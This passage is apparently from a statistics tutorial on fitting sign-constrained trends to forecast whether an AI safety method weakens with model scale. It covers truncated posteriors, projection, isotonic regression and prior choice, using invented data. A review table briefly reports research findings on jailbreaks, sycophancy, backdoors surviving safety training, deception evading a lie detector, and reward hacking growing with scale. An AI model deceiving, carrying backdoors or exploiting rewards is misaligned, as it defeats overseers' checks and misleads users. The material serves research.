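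With 100 training examples, the error is 1.0 at 50 features, 10 at 90, 1.0 again at 200 and 0.1 at 1,000. Someone who tested only 50 to 90 features could have very precise data and still get the direction wrong for large models. The error peaks where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Language models pretrained on huge amounts of text are usually far from that point, but repeated fine-tuning on a small data set might bring them near it.

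### Safety properties have no common direction

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026), a single-author preprint, collects published findings on how safety problems change with scale and adds some preregistered measurements. The table gives a selection from its review. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, and a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

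| Risk | Worse with scale | Better with scale | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Prompts with many examples of rule-breaking need fewer examples | Models trained on human feedback are harder to attack (2.7 to 52 billion parameters) | No link with size within families (7 to 70 billion) |
| Sycophancy | Larger language models are more sycophantic | Reliance on language shortcuts falls in one image-and-text family | Common across assistants |
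| Truthfulness | The largest pretrained models are the least truthful | Larger models are more accurate when the prompt asks for honesty | Accuracy rises but honesty does not |
| Deception and backdoors | Backdoors survive safety training best in the largest models | Undetected deception under a lie detector falls from 34% to 14% (1 to 405 billion) | None listed |
| Reward hacking | More capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards | A 6.9-billion model over-optimizes less than a 1-billion one | Weak dependence on model size, from two sizes |

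Most of these comparisons involve two to five sizes within one family, so individual entries may be as unreliable as the slope in the invented example. But some of the disagreements are real. As one family grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. The trend can also depend on the training method. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, but models without that training showed no trend.

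In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a similar mixture when they correlated safety benchmarks with a general capability score across 24 base models and 22 chat models. They set the signs so that a positive correlation means more capable models are safer. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.77 for SafetyBench and −0.86 for WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. For HarmBench's direct harmful requests, it was −0.51 among base models and 0.08 among chat models.

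Chat training is itself an intervention, and its effect on safety may grow with capability. In the HarmBench figures, models without chat training get less safe as capability rises, while chat-trained models don't. This is weak evidence, because the two groups are not matched pairs and a correlation doesn't give the size of a slope. Even so, knowing the direction for "safety" in general would be of little use to the team, which needs the direction for this behaviour, method and measure, and so far has only a mechanism as evidence for it.

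### Record scores rise by construction

Charts of AI progress often plot the best score so far. This series cannot fall, because each new value is the larger of the old record and the newest score. Its slope therefore can't be negative, so a non-negative slope is not evidence of how the next model will score. In the invented data, the best effect so far is 0.7 at every size, although the measured effect ends at 0.4.

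Noise also pushes records upward, so a chart of the best score so far can show steady progress when there is none. Suppose ten models have the same true score of 60%, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected record is 60% after one model, 61.7% after two, 63.1% after four and 64.6% after ten.

The bias is small when each new model improves on the last by much more than the noise, because few other models could then set the record by luck. It is larger when many models have similar abilities, so a growing number of releases can make a trend look steeper. Evaluators can avoid the problem by fitting the trend to all the models' scores. If they want to show just the record-holders, they can retest each one on new items and plot only the retest scores.

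### Checking the constraint against the data

Before imposing a constraint, the team should fit the line without it and calculate how much of the posterior lies on the permitted side. With a very wide prior centred on zero, the posterior for the slope is normal with mean −0.16 and standard deviation 0.27, and about 28% of it is above zero.

The prior put 50% there, so the data have lowered the probability of a positive slope. The ratio of the two shares is a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two models predicted the data:

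Bayes factor = P(slope > 0 given the data) / P(slope > 0 before the data) = 0.276 / 0.5 = 0.55

The formula works because the constrained model uses the unconstrained model's prior with the negative half removed, which doubles the density on the positive half. The constrained model's average likelihood is therefore twice what positive slopes contribute to the unconstrained model's average likelihood. *Simple Bayesian testing of scientific expectations in linear regression models* (2018) uses this ratio for constraints on regression coefficients, and Mulder extends it to sets of competing hypotheses.

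A factor of 0.55 means that the unconstrained model predicted the data 1.8 times as well as the constrained one. This is only weak evidence against the belief that the effect grows, because noise can easily produce a downward slope even when it does. But a team that started at even odds between a rising and a falling effect would now put 72% on a falling one, so the result gives no reason to be confident in the belief either.

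With a symmetric prior, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 2, because the posterior share cannot exceed 100%, but it can fall as close to zero as the data warrant. Even a hundred precise measurements of a rising effect would favour the constrained model only two to one, because the unconstrained model also allows a rising effect. To decide which direction is right, the team should compare the two signs with each other. That ratio has no upper limit, and here it is 0.276/0.724, or 0.38.

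This works only if the prior is symmetric about zero. Some default methods centre it on the fitted value instead. If the fitted slope is far above zero, such a prior puts nearly all its weight above zero too, and the Bayes factor stays near 1 however strong the evidence is. *Combining support for hypotheses over heterogeneous studies with Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2023) re-centres the prior on the boundary for this reason. *BIC extensions for order-constrained model selection* (Mulder and Raftery, 2018) found that a prior centred on the null value also gave fewer wrong conclusions. The prior's width matters less here. The narrower prior from the first fit, with a standard deviation of 0.27, gives a Bayes factor of 0.67.

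A flexible curve has no single slope to check. In *Automatic monotonicity detection for Gaussian Processes*, Siivola, Piironen and Vehtari (2016) fit the curve freely, then with a rising shape imposed, and then with a falling one. They accept a direction only if imposing it worsens the fit slightly and imposing the opposite worsens it a lot. By that standard, the invented data have no detectable direction. When the method does find a direction, the finding applies to the range of the data, and extending it beyond that range requires a further assumption.

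### Leaving room for error

A *soft* constraint favours one sign without ruling out the other. In the simplest version, the team states a probability that the slope is positive and uses a wide prior of the same shape on each side of zero. It then multiplies its prior odds by 0.38. The last column below repeats the calculation for the same fitted slope, but with a standard error of 0.09 on each measurement instead of 0.3. Reaching that precision would take about 11 times as much data, including more training runs.

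| Prior probability of a positive slope | With the present data | With 11 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 2% |
| 75% | 53% | 7% |
| 90% | 77% | 18% |
| 99% | 97% | 70% |
| 100% (hard constraint) | 100% | 100% |

Being 99% sure of the direction instead of 100% barely changes the conclusions from the present data, but it leaves room to revise the belief if better data contradict it.

The team could instead mix a constrained and an unconstrained model, with a prior weight of 50% on each. The data would lower the constrained model's weight to 36%. This is equivalent to the 75% row, because the unconstrained model puts half of its 50% on positive slopes. Mulder warns that equal weights look neutral but imply a belief about direction that the analyst never stated. They can also lead to contradictions. In one of his examples, equal weights gave 12% to the hypothesis that two effects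 are positive and in a certain order. A second analyst, with the same data and equal weights over fewer hypotheses, gave 3% to the broader claim that the effects are not both zero. Mulder recommends reporting the prior probabilities, posterior probabilities and Bayes factors together.

*Inference for a constrained parameter in presence of an uncertain constraint* (Marchand and Nicoleris, 2018) treats the boundary as uncertain. The slope must exceed a bound that is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. If s is zero, the slope must be positive, and its estimate for the invented data becomes +0.17. The estimate is +0.05 with s = 0.27 and −0.03 with s = 0.46.

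They compare the average squared errors of these estimates. When the true value satisfies the constraint, all of them beat the ordinary estimate that ignores it, except that the hard version only ties when the true value is exactly zero. The softer versions gain less than the hard one far inside the permitted region, but they do better near the boundary, and their errors grow less if the belief is wrong. The version with s = 0.46 in the team's units beats the ordinary estimate until the true slope is about 0.94 standard errors below zero, or −0.25, so the team could be moderately wrong about the direction and still gain from using its belief.

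Gress and Davidson's *Parameter Sign Constrained Regression* is meant for models with many coefficients. It lets coefficients take the wrong sign as long as the violations sum to no more than λ, so λ = 0 allows none. If the team had slopes for 20 behaviours and suspected that two or three of its expected signs were wrong, without knowing which, the fit could allow violations where the data contradicted those signs most strongly. With one slope, the method only moves the slope's lower bound from zero to −λ, and four points are too few to choose λ well.

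### Hard or soft

A correct constraint removes error that a small data set alone cannot. Mulder and Raftery add that order constraints increase statistical power, because a more specific model that fits well receives more support. But in a later paper, Mulder notes that the constraint gives no extra power to reject a zero effect if the prior probability of a constrained hypothesis is proportional to the share of the parameter space it covers. To get that extra power, an analyst has to put more prior probability on the expected direction, and needs grounds for doing so.

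The main objection to a hard constraint is that no amount of data can correct it. Gress and Davidson note that regressions with hard sign constraints can perform arbitrarily badly when the signs are wrong. The consequences of a mistake also depend on how the constraint is used. Wrongly assuming that a dangerous capability never falls with scale probably makes an evaluator too cautious, but a team that wrongly assumes its safety method never weakens as models grow may deploy a large model with most of that protection gone.

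A hard constraint is therefore appropriate when the direction is mathematically necessary, and perhaps for broad capabilities that have risen over a wide range in many independent model families. The team has only one mechanism and one model family to go on, and published safety trends run in both directions. If it thought before testing that there was an 80% chance the effect would not weaken, it should now lower that to about 60%. It can still fit the constrained line to see what its belief would imply, as long as it reports the unconstrained fit alongside.

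## Fitting a trend whose slope may have only one sign

Suppose the team acts on its belief and fits a line whose slope cannot be negative. On the invented data, different ways of doing this give forecasts for the trillion-parameter model that range from 0.55 to 0.92, even though the measurements and the belief are the same in every case.

### The constrained line

It helps to measure scale from the centre of the tested range, x = 0.75. The model is then

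effect = m + b·(x − 0.75) + error, with b ≥ 0

Here m is the effect at the centre, and each error is normal with the known standard error of 0.3. Centring makes the estimates of m and b independent of each other, so the likelihood splits into two factors:

likelihood ∝ exp(−(m − 0.55)² / (2 × 0.15²)) × exp(−(b + 0.16)² / (2 × 0.27²))

If the standard errors differed between sizes, the team would weight each point by one over its squared standard error and use the weighted average of x as the centre.

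The simplest prior that satisfies the constraint is flat for m, flat for b from zero upwards, and zero for negative b. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives a normal curve for b, centred on −0.16, with everything below zero cut off. The remaining part has 28% of the area under the original curve, and dividing by 28% makes it a probability distribution again, called a *truncated normal*. A truncated normal prior also gives a truncated normal posterior. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) shows that this posterior is the usual normal posterior, cut off at the same bounds as the prior.

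To find the mean, write b̂ for the unconstrained slope and s for its standard error. Any slope can be written as b̂ + s·t, and the constraint only allows values of t above −b̂/s. Over that range, the average of a standard normal t is φ(b̂/s)/Φ(b̂/s), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. Therefore

posterior mean of b = b̂ + s · φ(b̂/s) / Φ(b̂/s)

In the example, b̂/s is −0.60 and the ratio is 1.21, so the posterior mean is −0.16 + 0.27 × 1.21, or about 0.17. The forecast at x = 3 is 0.55 + 2.25 × 0.165 = 0.92, compared with 0.19 from the unconstrained line. An effect of 0.92 would reduce a 20% rate of the unwanted behaviour to 9%, while an effect of 0.19 would reduce it to 17%.

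### Where the rise comes from

This rise comes from the constraint, not the data. The measured effects drift downwards, and the largest is 0.7. The posterior for the slope is highest at zero and falls from there, so a flat line fits better than any rising one. The posterior mean is positive only because the constraint excludes negative slopes and keeps the tail of positive ones.

The length of that tail depends on the measurement noise. The table shows the calculation for the same fitted slope of −0.16 at different noise levels.

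| Standard error of each measurement | Standard error of the slope | Posterior mean slope | Forecast at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.62 |

Doubling the noise raises the forecast by half. A team that evaluated its method less carefully would therefore be more optimistic about it, which is clearly wrong. With better data, the pull away from zero fades and the forecast approaches 0.55, the value for a constant effect. The constraint also matters little when the data support it. If the fitted slope had been +0.5 with the present noise, the constraint would have added only 0.02.

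Constrained forecasts are also too high on average over repeated data sets. Suppose the true effect is 0.55 at every size. The unconstrained forecasts would scatter evenly around 0.55. With the constraint, the posterior mean of the slope would average 0.24, and the forecasts would average about 1.1, twice the true effect.

This estimator is nevertheless *minimax* and *admissible* when the constraint is true, according to a 1961 proof by Katz that Marchand and Nicoleris cite. Minimax means that no other estimator has a smaller worst-case average squared error. Admissible means that no other estimator does at least as well for every permitted slope and better for some. But this estimator's worst case is a true slope of exactly zero, where its average squared error only ties with that of the unconstrained estimate. Upward bias accounts for about 82% of its error there, whereas the unconstrained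 estimate has no bias. Despite the tie, a team deciding whether to rely on a safety method shouldn't treat the two as equally good, because the bias always makes the method look better than it is.

Much of the long tail comes from the flat prior. It gives slopes between 10 and 11 as much weight as slopes between 0 and 1, so it is less neutral than it looks. *A default prior for regression coefficients* (2018) likewise concludes that a flat prior is very informative about a coefficient's sign and magnitude. A prior that favors modest slopes shortens the tail, as the next section shows.

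### Non-negative least squares

*Non-negative least squares* picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors among those with a permitted slope. For a single slope, the estimate is max(0, b̂). *Likelihood-Based Confidence Curves for Bounded Parameters* (Reiersrud, Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues, 2026) explains the corresponding estimate for a normal mean that cannot be negative. The invented data give a slope of exactly 0 and a forecast of 0.55.

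This is also the peak of the flat-prior posterior from the previous calculation. So the forecasts of 0.55 and 0.92 differ only in whether the team reports that posterior's peak or its mean.

Neither non-negative least squares nor the posterior mean is better for every true slope. If the true slope is zero, non-negative least squares returns exactly zero half the time, and its average squared error is half that of the unconstrained estimate. It is still biased upwards because the other half of its estimates are positive. The average over all its estimates is 0.11, which corresponds to an average forecast of 0.79. If the true slope is 0.27, one standard error above zero, the posterior mean has the lower average squared error, at 59% of the unconstrained estimate's, compared with 76% for non-negative least squares.

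If the team writes the line as a + b·x, without centring, the unconstrained fit has a = 0.67. Setting the slope to zero and keeping that intercept would wrongly give a forecast of 0.67. Because the errors in a and b are correlated, the best intercept changes when the slope is fixed at zero, and the best flat line has a = 0.55. Reiersrud and colleagues give the general formula for how far a free parameter moves when a correlated one reaches its bound. With a centred scale the correlation is zero, so m does not change. Many ready-made routines also restrict every coefficient, including the intercept, but the team should leave the intercept free because a method could do harm at some sizes.

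### Modelling the logarithm of the slope

Another approach is to write b = exp(u) and let u take any value, which guarantees a positive slope. *Posterior Projection for Inference in Constrained Spaces* (Astfalck, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists such transformations among the standard ways to enforce constraints.

On these data, the approach gives no answer until the team adds a prior. The best-fitting slope is zero, which corresponds to u = −∞, so an optimizer keeps lowering u and never converges. A flat prior on u doesn't help, because it puts infinite weight on slopes close to zero, and the data don't rule those slopes out.

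With a normal prior on u, the forecast depends heavily on where the prior is centred. A prior centred on a slope of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a posterior mean slope of 0.09 and a forecast of 0.76. Centring it on a slope of 0.01 gives a forecast of 0.58. We can't distinguish a slope of 0.1 from one of 0.01 using four noisy points, although a factor of ten is a large distance on a log scale.

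### Projecting the unconstrained posterior

Astfalck and colleagues recommend fitting the model without the constraint and then moving each posterior draw to the nearest permitted value. For a single slope, this means replacing every negative draw with zero. Discarding the negative draws instead would give the truncated posterior.

In the invented example, 72% of the draws are negative, so the projected posterior has a 72% probability of a slope of exactly zero. The remaining 28% has the same shape as the truncated normal. The mean slope is 0.28 × 0.165, or about 0.05, and the forecast is 0.65.

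In the unconstrained analysis with a flat prior, the 72% was the probability that the effect falls with scale. Projection relabels it as the probability that the effect is constant, which the team justifies by its belief that a fall is impossible. Astfalck and colleagues also prove that, in general, no prior fixed before seeing the data would produce the projected posterior through Bayes' rule. An equivalent prior exists, but it depends on the data. They regard this as extra flexibility, but it means that the team couldn't describe the 72% as the result of updating a stated prior belief.

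In practice, projection can work better than truncation. One of their case studies uses a table of patients with bleeding around the brain, sorted by treatment dose and outcome, and assumes that higher doses shift outcomes in one direction. The expected number of patients per cell differed from the observed number by an average of 16.0 with a truncated prior and 5.0 with projection. Intervals from projection also had better coverage in their simulations. Some of projection's advantage may come from the sampler they used for the truncated posterior, which moved slowly through the possible values.

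When the model has several parameters, the result of projection also depends on how "nearest" is defined. If the team clipped the slopes of the uncentred line and left each draw's intercept unchanged, the forecast would be 0.81 instead of 0.65. To avoid this, Astfalck and colleagues suggest a distance that accounts for the posterior correlations, so that the intercept moves with the slope. Clipping the slope of a centred line gives the same result without extra work.

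| Method | Slope | Forecast at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Non-negative least squares | 0 | 0.55 |
| Projected posterior, mean | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Logarithm of the slope, prior centred on 0.1, mean | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Truncated posterior with a flat prior, mean | 0.17 | 0.92 |

The constrained methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to a slope at or near zero. The team believes that the effect "does not weaken", so a constant effect is a real possibility. The truncated posterior with a flat prior gives that possibility very little weight, so its mean is a poor default with so few points. Non-negative least squares is a reasonable simple summary, as long as the team does not present its estimate of zero as a measurement.

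### Writing and checking the code

In a probabilistic programming language, the user writes down the model and the software draws samples from the posterior. In Stan, a widely used one, the constraint takes a few characters:

```
data {
  int<lower=1> n;
  vector[n] x;            // scale, centred
  vector[n] y;            // measured effects
  vector<lower=0>[n] se;  // known standard errors
}
parameters {
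  real m;
  real<lower=0> b;        // the sign constraint
}
model {
  y ~ normal(m + b * x, se);
}
```

If a parameter has no stated prior, Stan gives it a flat one over its declared range, so this program fits the truncated posterior. Stan samples the logarithm of b internally but corrects for the change of variable, so the prior is flat on b rather than on its logarithm, and the program runs without trouble on these data. A team that writes b = exp(u) itself has to choose between a flat prior on b and a flat prior on u.

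The invented example is useful for testing because the exact answer is known: the draws of b should have a mean of 0.165 and a standard deviation of 0.135. On real data, the team should run several chains from different starting points and check that they agree. It should also look for *divergent transitions*, which are warnings that the sampler's numerical path went wrong and that the sampler may have missed part of the posterior.

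Divergences become more likely in larger models. In *Horseshoe and regression coefficients with bounds*, a thread on Stan's discussion forum, a user put lower bounds on ten coefficients with a horseshoe prior, which pulls most coefficients towards zero and lets a few be large. Many divergences appeared before the user had added any data. The bounds may not have been the cause, because another participant replied that horseshoe priors are usually difficult to sample from. One suggested fix was to leave the coefficients unconstrained and exponentiate them. Another fix applies when the slopes for several behaviours come from a shared distribution with mean μ and spread τ. The program samples a standardized value for each slope and computes the slope as μ plus τ times that value. To keep the slope from going negative, the lower bound on the standardized value has to be −μ/τ instead of zero.

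The forum's code for this second fix also shifts the prior for μ and τ towards values that make positive slopes likely. The bound depends on μ and τ, so the probability left after cutting off the forbidden part depends on them too, and the code doesn't divide by it. Dividing by it would give a different model, and an analyst could defend either one.

None of these checks can show whether the constraint is right, because a sampler will explore a badly mistaken posterior as smoothly as a correct one. If the histogram of b peaks at zero, the unconstrained fit is worth another look.

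### Curves with no fixed shape

So far the team has assumed a straight line. If the team trusts only the direction of the trend, it can fit a curve that never falls but can otherwise take any shape.

*Isotonic regression* is the simplest version. It assigns a fitted value to each measured scale so that the values never decrease and the sum of squared errors is as small as possible. The standard algorithm replaces neighbours that are in the wrong order with their average. In the invented data, 0.7 comes before 0.5, so both become 0.6. The third value is also 0.6 and can stay. The fourth is 0.4, which is too low, and averaging it with the third gives 0.5. That is still below the 0.6 before it, so all four values become their average, 0.55. Non-negative least squares gives the same fit here. If the last measurement had been 0.8, the isotonic fit would have been 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8.

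Isotonic fits have steps, which are hard to believe in a scaling trend. *Monotone splines* give smoother curves by adding up simple building blocks, each of which rises over a short stretch of the scale and is flat elsewhere:

f(x) = c + ξ₁ψ₁(x) + ξ₂ψ₂(x) + … + ξ_N ψ_N(x), with every ξ ≥ 0

If every block ψ rises and every coefficient ξ is non-negative, the sum can't fall anywhere. The problem is then the same as before, with N constrained coefficients instead of one slope.

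A *Gaussian process* is a prior over whole curves. The values at any set of points are jointly normal, and nearby values are more strongly correlated than distant ones. One way to make it monotone is to require a positive slope at chosen points, but the curve can still dip between them. *Bayesian Monotone Regression Using Gaussian Process Projection* (Lin and Dunson, 2013) instead projects each posterior draw onto the nearest curve that never falls. A draw that falls throughout becomes a flat line at its average, as the four invented effects did under isotonic regression.

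Lin and Dunson tested projection on six known curves with 100 noisy observations each. It reduced the typical error by 25% when the true curve was flat, from 0.151 to 0.113, but by only about 2% when it was a rising straight line. The constraint helps where noise would otherwise make the fitted curve dip, which happens most when the true curve is flat. A monotone spline from earlier work did better than projection on the flat and S-shaped curves and worse on the other four.

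Jensen (2026), in *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions*, conditions the process on having no negative slope anywhere in an interval. One of the paper's examples shows the same reversal as the invented data, using 221 laser measurements of mercury in the air near an Italian geothermal plant. The mercury concentration at any distance is proportional to the slope of the fitted curve. At about 503 metres, the unconstrained estimate was −42 nanograms per cubic metre, with a 94% probability that the concentration was negative. Adding the constraint changed the estimate to +12, with a 95% interval from 1 to 31, but hardly changed the fitted curve.

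The constraint is much better justified there than in the team's case, because a concentration can't be negative, although the link between slope and concentration is an approximation, which leaves some room for error. The interval's lower end is above zero, but this isn't evidence that the slope is positive. This kind of posterior gives no probability to a slope of exactly zero, so an interval that leaves out 2.5% at each end will lie above zero whatever the data. Jensen points out that his model allows nearly flat stretches but that exactly flat ones would require a different prior.

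### Between the points and beyond them

A monotone curve is most useful for estimating values between measured points. Suppose a capability score is 40% at 3.2 billion parameters and 55% at 10 billion. If the trend never falls, a model with 5.6 billion parameters must score between 40% and 55%, apart from measurement noise. Testing more sizes in between narrows this range.

Beyond the largest tested model, monotonicity still sets a lower limit on the effect but no upper limit. The effect at 1 trillion parameters must be at least as large as at 32 billion. A curve that stays at 0.55 and one that climbs to 5 just after the last measurement fit the invented data equally well. If the quantity has a natural maximum, that maximum is the upper limit, but the resulting range is often too wide to be useful. For example, a model family that has reached 70% on a test would score between 70% and 100%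 at the next size.

Software will still produce a forecast past the last data point, and the user should check what determines it. Isotonic regression has no fitted value there, so many programs repeat the last one. A spline made of the blocks described above goes flat after its final block. The user could add blocks that reach 1 trillion parameters, but no measurement would directly inform their coefficients, so the forecast would depend on the prior for those coefficients and on how many blocks the user added. An ordinary Gaussian process returns to its prior mean far from the data. A monotone one cannot drift down, so it either stays level or rises by an amount the prior determines. In Jensen's method, the guarantee applies only to the interval the user specifies, which in his examples is the range of the data.

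The constraint can determine the fitted slope even at the edge of the data. Jensen also fitted 13 measurements of a leaf's rate of carbon absorption at different light levels, assuming that each extra unit of light adds no more absorption than the one before. Absorption rose between the two brightest measurements, yet 95% of the constrained curves were falling at the brightest point. Jensen attributes the inferred decline to the constraint and the prior, and warns against reading it as evidence that bright light harms the leaf.

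The straight line can forecast a specific effect at 1 trillion parameters because it assumes that the slope between 1 and 32 billion continues unchanged. A monotone curve doesn't assume this, so it can't give such a forecast, but the team can use it to check the line. If the curve bends noticeably within the tested range, a constant slope is doubtful even there.

### Many constrained coefficients

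The pull away from zero gets worse as the number of constrained coefficients grows, if the coefficients are positively correlated. *Mass-shifting phenomenon of truncated multivariate normal priors* (Zhou, Ray and colleagues, 2021) shows this for the usual prior for monotone splines, a joint normal distribution centred on zero and cut off so that every coefficient is non-negative. As coefficients are added, each one taken separately becomes less likely to be near zero, even though the joint density is still highest where all of them are zero and the curve is flat.

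If every coefficient has variance 1 before the sign constraint is applied, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, then each coefficient can be written as the sum of a shared part and an individual part with equal variance. The coefficients are all positive only if the shared part outweighs the most negative individual part. With more coefficients, the most negative individual part tends to be lower, so the constraint selects larger values of the shared part, which raises every coefficient.

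| Number of constrained coefficients | Prior mean of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 1.63 |

Zhou and colleagues prove a general version for correlations that extend across a band of K neighbouring coefficients. If the correlations are strong enough, the probability that a given coefficient lies below a small value δ is at most a constant times

δ · √(log K) · K^(−G)

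where G is a positive number that depends on the correlations. The bound shrinks towards zero as the band widens. The effect needs both ingredients. With correlation but no cut, or with a cut but no correlation, the probability doesn't depend on the number of coefficients at all.

The posterior has the same problem wherever the true curve is flat. In one of their simulations, with 100 observations and 50 coefficients, the method recovered a steadily rising curve well. On a curve with a nearly flat stretch, the estimate had a large bias, and the 95% intervals missed the truth over a substantial part of the range. With 500 observations, increasing the number of coefficients from 50 to 250 made the bias noticeably larger. Analysts normally add coefficients as they collect more data, so more data may not remove the bias.

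An evaluator with only four model sizes could run into the same problem by fitting many slopes at once. Suppose the team measures 20 behaviours, constrains all 20 slopes to be non-negative, and lets them share information through correlated priors. With the correlation of 0.5 used above, the prior mean of each slope rises from 0.80 to 1.40 in units of its standard deviation before truncation. The fit would then tend to show the method improving with scale on behaviours where its effect is constant.

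Zhou and colleagues discuss several remedies. Some earlier methods gave each coefficient a positive probability of being exactly zero, which lets the curve be exactly flat, but this is awkward to combine with correlated coefficients. Their own proposal multiplies each coefficient by two extra factors:

new coefficient = τ · λ · old coefficient

All the coefficients share the factor τ, which can shrink the whole curve towards flatness, and each coefficient also has its own factor λ. Both factors have half-Cauchy priors, which put plenty of weight near zero but also have long tails, so a coefficient can be tiny or large depending on the data. In simulations with 300 training observations, the version with both factors predicted new data best. Using τ alone improved the fit on the flat stretch but made it harder to fit a change from flat to steep.

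They also report that projecting an unconstrained fit or relaxing the constraint avoids the bias, though how far an analyst relaxes it probably matters. In *Efficient Bayesian shape-restricted function estimation with constrained Gaussian process priors*, Ray, Pati and Bhattacharya (2019) replace the sharp cut at zero with a smooth weight of 1/(1 + exp(−ηξ)) for each coefficient ξ. They did this for speed, because samplers move slowly through a truncated distribution with many correlated coefficients. They recommend η = 50 because it reproduces the hard constraint very closely, so it would presumably reproduce the bias as well. A smaller η would leave more room for negative coefficients, but how much a given η softens the constraint depends on the coefficients' units. At η = 50, a coefficient of −0.05 still has about 8% of the full weight. This barely softens the constraint if typical coefficients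 are around 5, but softens it noticeably if they are around 0.1.

The team can test any method for this bias before using real results. It simulates many sets of measurements from a constant effect, using the model sizes and standard errors of the real evaluation, and fits a trend to each set. If the fitted trends rise on average, that average rise is the part of any real forecast that would appear even if the effect were constant.

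## Choosing a prior for the size of the trend

Believing that the effect does not weaken with scale leaves open how much it grows. Slopes of 0.01 and 1 both fit that belief, but they give effects of 0.57 and 2.8 at 1 trillion parameters. The invented data make a slope near 1 very unlikely, but their standard error of 0.27 is too large to do more than barely separate 0.01 from 0.2, so the forecast depends heavily on how the prior weights such slopes. *Dangers of the Defaults*, a tutorial on a related family of models, warns that the prior has more influence when samples are small and that most software's default priors are extremely wide. For example, one popular program gives regression coefficients a normal prior with a standard deviation of 100,000.

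### Half-normal priors

A half-normal prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with its negative half removed. It makes small slopes more likely than large ones, and its scale τ sets how large we expect the slope to be. About 68% of the prior lies below τ and 95% below 2τ, and the mean is about 0.8τ.

The calculation is the same as for the flat prior in the last section, except that the prior first pulls the fitted slope towards zero. With b̂ for the fitted slope and s for its standard error,

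μ = b̂ · τ² / (τ² + s²), σ = s·τ / √(τ² + s²)

posterior mean of b = μ + σ · φ(μ/σ) / Φ(μ/σ)

With τ = 0.5, μ is −0.124 and σ is 0.236, so the posterior mean is 0.15 and the forecast is 0.55 + 2.25 × 0.15 = 0.89. The last column of the table uses the full normal distribution with the same scale, which allows negative slopes.

| Scale of the prior | Posterior mean slope | Forecast at 1 trillion | Forecast with both signs allowed |
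|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Flat | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

With a prior scale of 0.1, the expected slope is 0.08 before the team sees the data and 0.07 after, so the forecast of 0.70 comes mostly from the prior the team chose. The sign constraint matters less when the prior is narrow, adding 0.2 to the forecast at a scale of 0.1 and 0.6 at a scale of 0.5.

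Noisier data make a constrained forecast more optimistic, and a fixed prior also limits this effect. Doubling the measurement noise raises the forecast from 0.92 to 1.39 with a flat prior, but only from 0.80 to 0.87 with a prior scale of 0.2.

### Why a flat prior is not neutral

A flat prior's weight on very large slopes distorts both the size of the estimate and the evidence about its sign, though analysts often choose this prior to keep their own opinions out of the result. *A default prior for regression coefficients* quantifies both distortions.

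Noise alone makes estimates too large in absolute size. If the true slope is zero, the absolute values of the team's fitted slopes will average 0.21, or 0.8 standard errors. A flat prior adds to this overestimate. After a fitted slope of −0.16, it gives a posterior mean of 0.25 for the slope's absolute size.

A flat prior can exaggerate confidence in the sign of the slope, which matters for a team that hasn't yet imposed a constraint. If a fitted slope is two standard errors above zero, a flat prior gives a 98% probability that the true slope is positive. A prior that is symmetric about zero and has a single peak there gives at most 98%.

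The paper's proposed default is a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the coefficient's standard error. The posterior mean is then half the fitted value, and the probability of a positive slope falls from 98% to 92%. The first fit used this prior and gave a forecast of 0.37. The prior is neutral about the slope's sign in the sense that, before any data arrive, every final probability of a positive slope from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

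The paper also checked this default against 576 p-values from 50 biomedical articles. The best-fitting prior had a standard deviation of 1.28 standard errors. The paper argues that this estimate is probably too high because researchers tend to report inflated associations, although leaving out p-values below 0.001 would have lowered it.

This default isn't ideal for the team, because it gets wider as the data get noisier. Its positive half gives a forecast of 0.83, which would rise to 1.17 if the noise doubled. The paper advises against the default when outside information is available, when the p-value is below 0.001, and when there are enough coefficients to estimate a prior from them. It also advises against using the default for an intercept, which has no particular reason to be near zero. The team's flat prior on the average effect m is therefore less of a problem than a flat prior on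 the slope.

### Near zero and in the tail

Other one-sided priors differ from the half-normal in how much probability they give to slopes near zero and to very large ones. The table compares five of them on the invented data. Each puts 90% of its probability below a slope of 0.33, matching a half-normal with a scale of 0.2. The gamma prior has shape 2, and the logarithm of the slope has a standard deviation of 1 under the log-normal prior.

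| Prior | Probability of a slope below 0.01 | Probability of a slope above 1 | Forecast at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 4% | Below 0.001% | 0.80 |
| Exponential | 7% | 0.09% | 0.75 |
| Half-Cauchy | 12% | 3% | 0.68 |
| Gamma | 0.7% | 0.01% | 0.82 |
| Log-normal | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.75 |

The half-Cauchy has by far the heaviest tail but gives the lowest forecast. The data already make very large slopes unlikely, so the forecast depends mainly on how much probability the prior puts close to zero. If the measurements were much noisier, the tail would matter more.

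*justify my love* (2018), a blog post on choosing priors, recommends a prior that peaks at zero and decreases away from it. The post discusses the standard deviation of a random effect, which measures how much groups differ, but the same reasoning applies to a slope. Zero corresponds to a simpler model, which for the team is a constant effect, and a prior that peaks there lets the analysis settle on that model unless the data support a more complicated one. *Penalising model component complexity* (Simpson, Rue and colleagues, 2014) turns this idea into a general method, in which the analyst names the simpler model and sets how strongly the prior penalizes departures from it.

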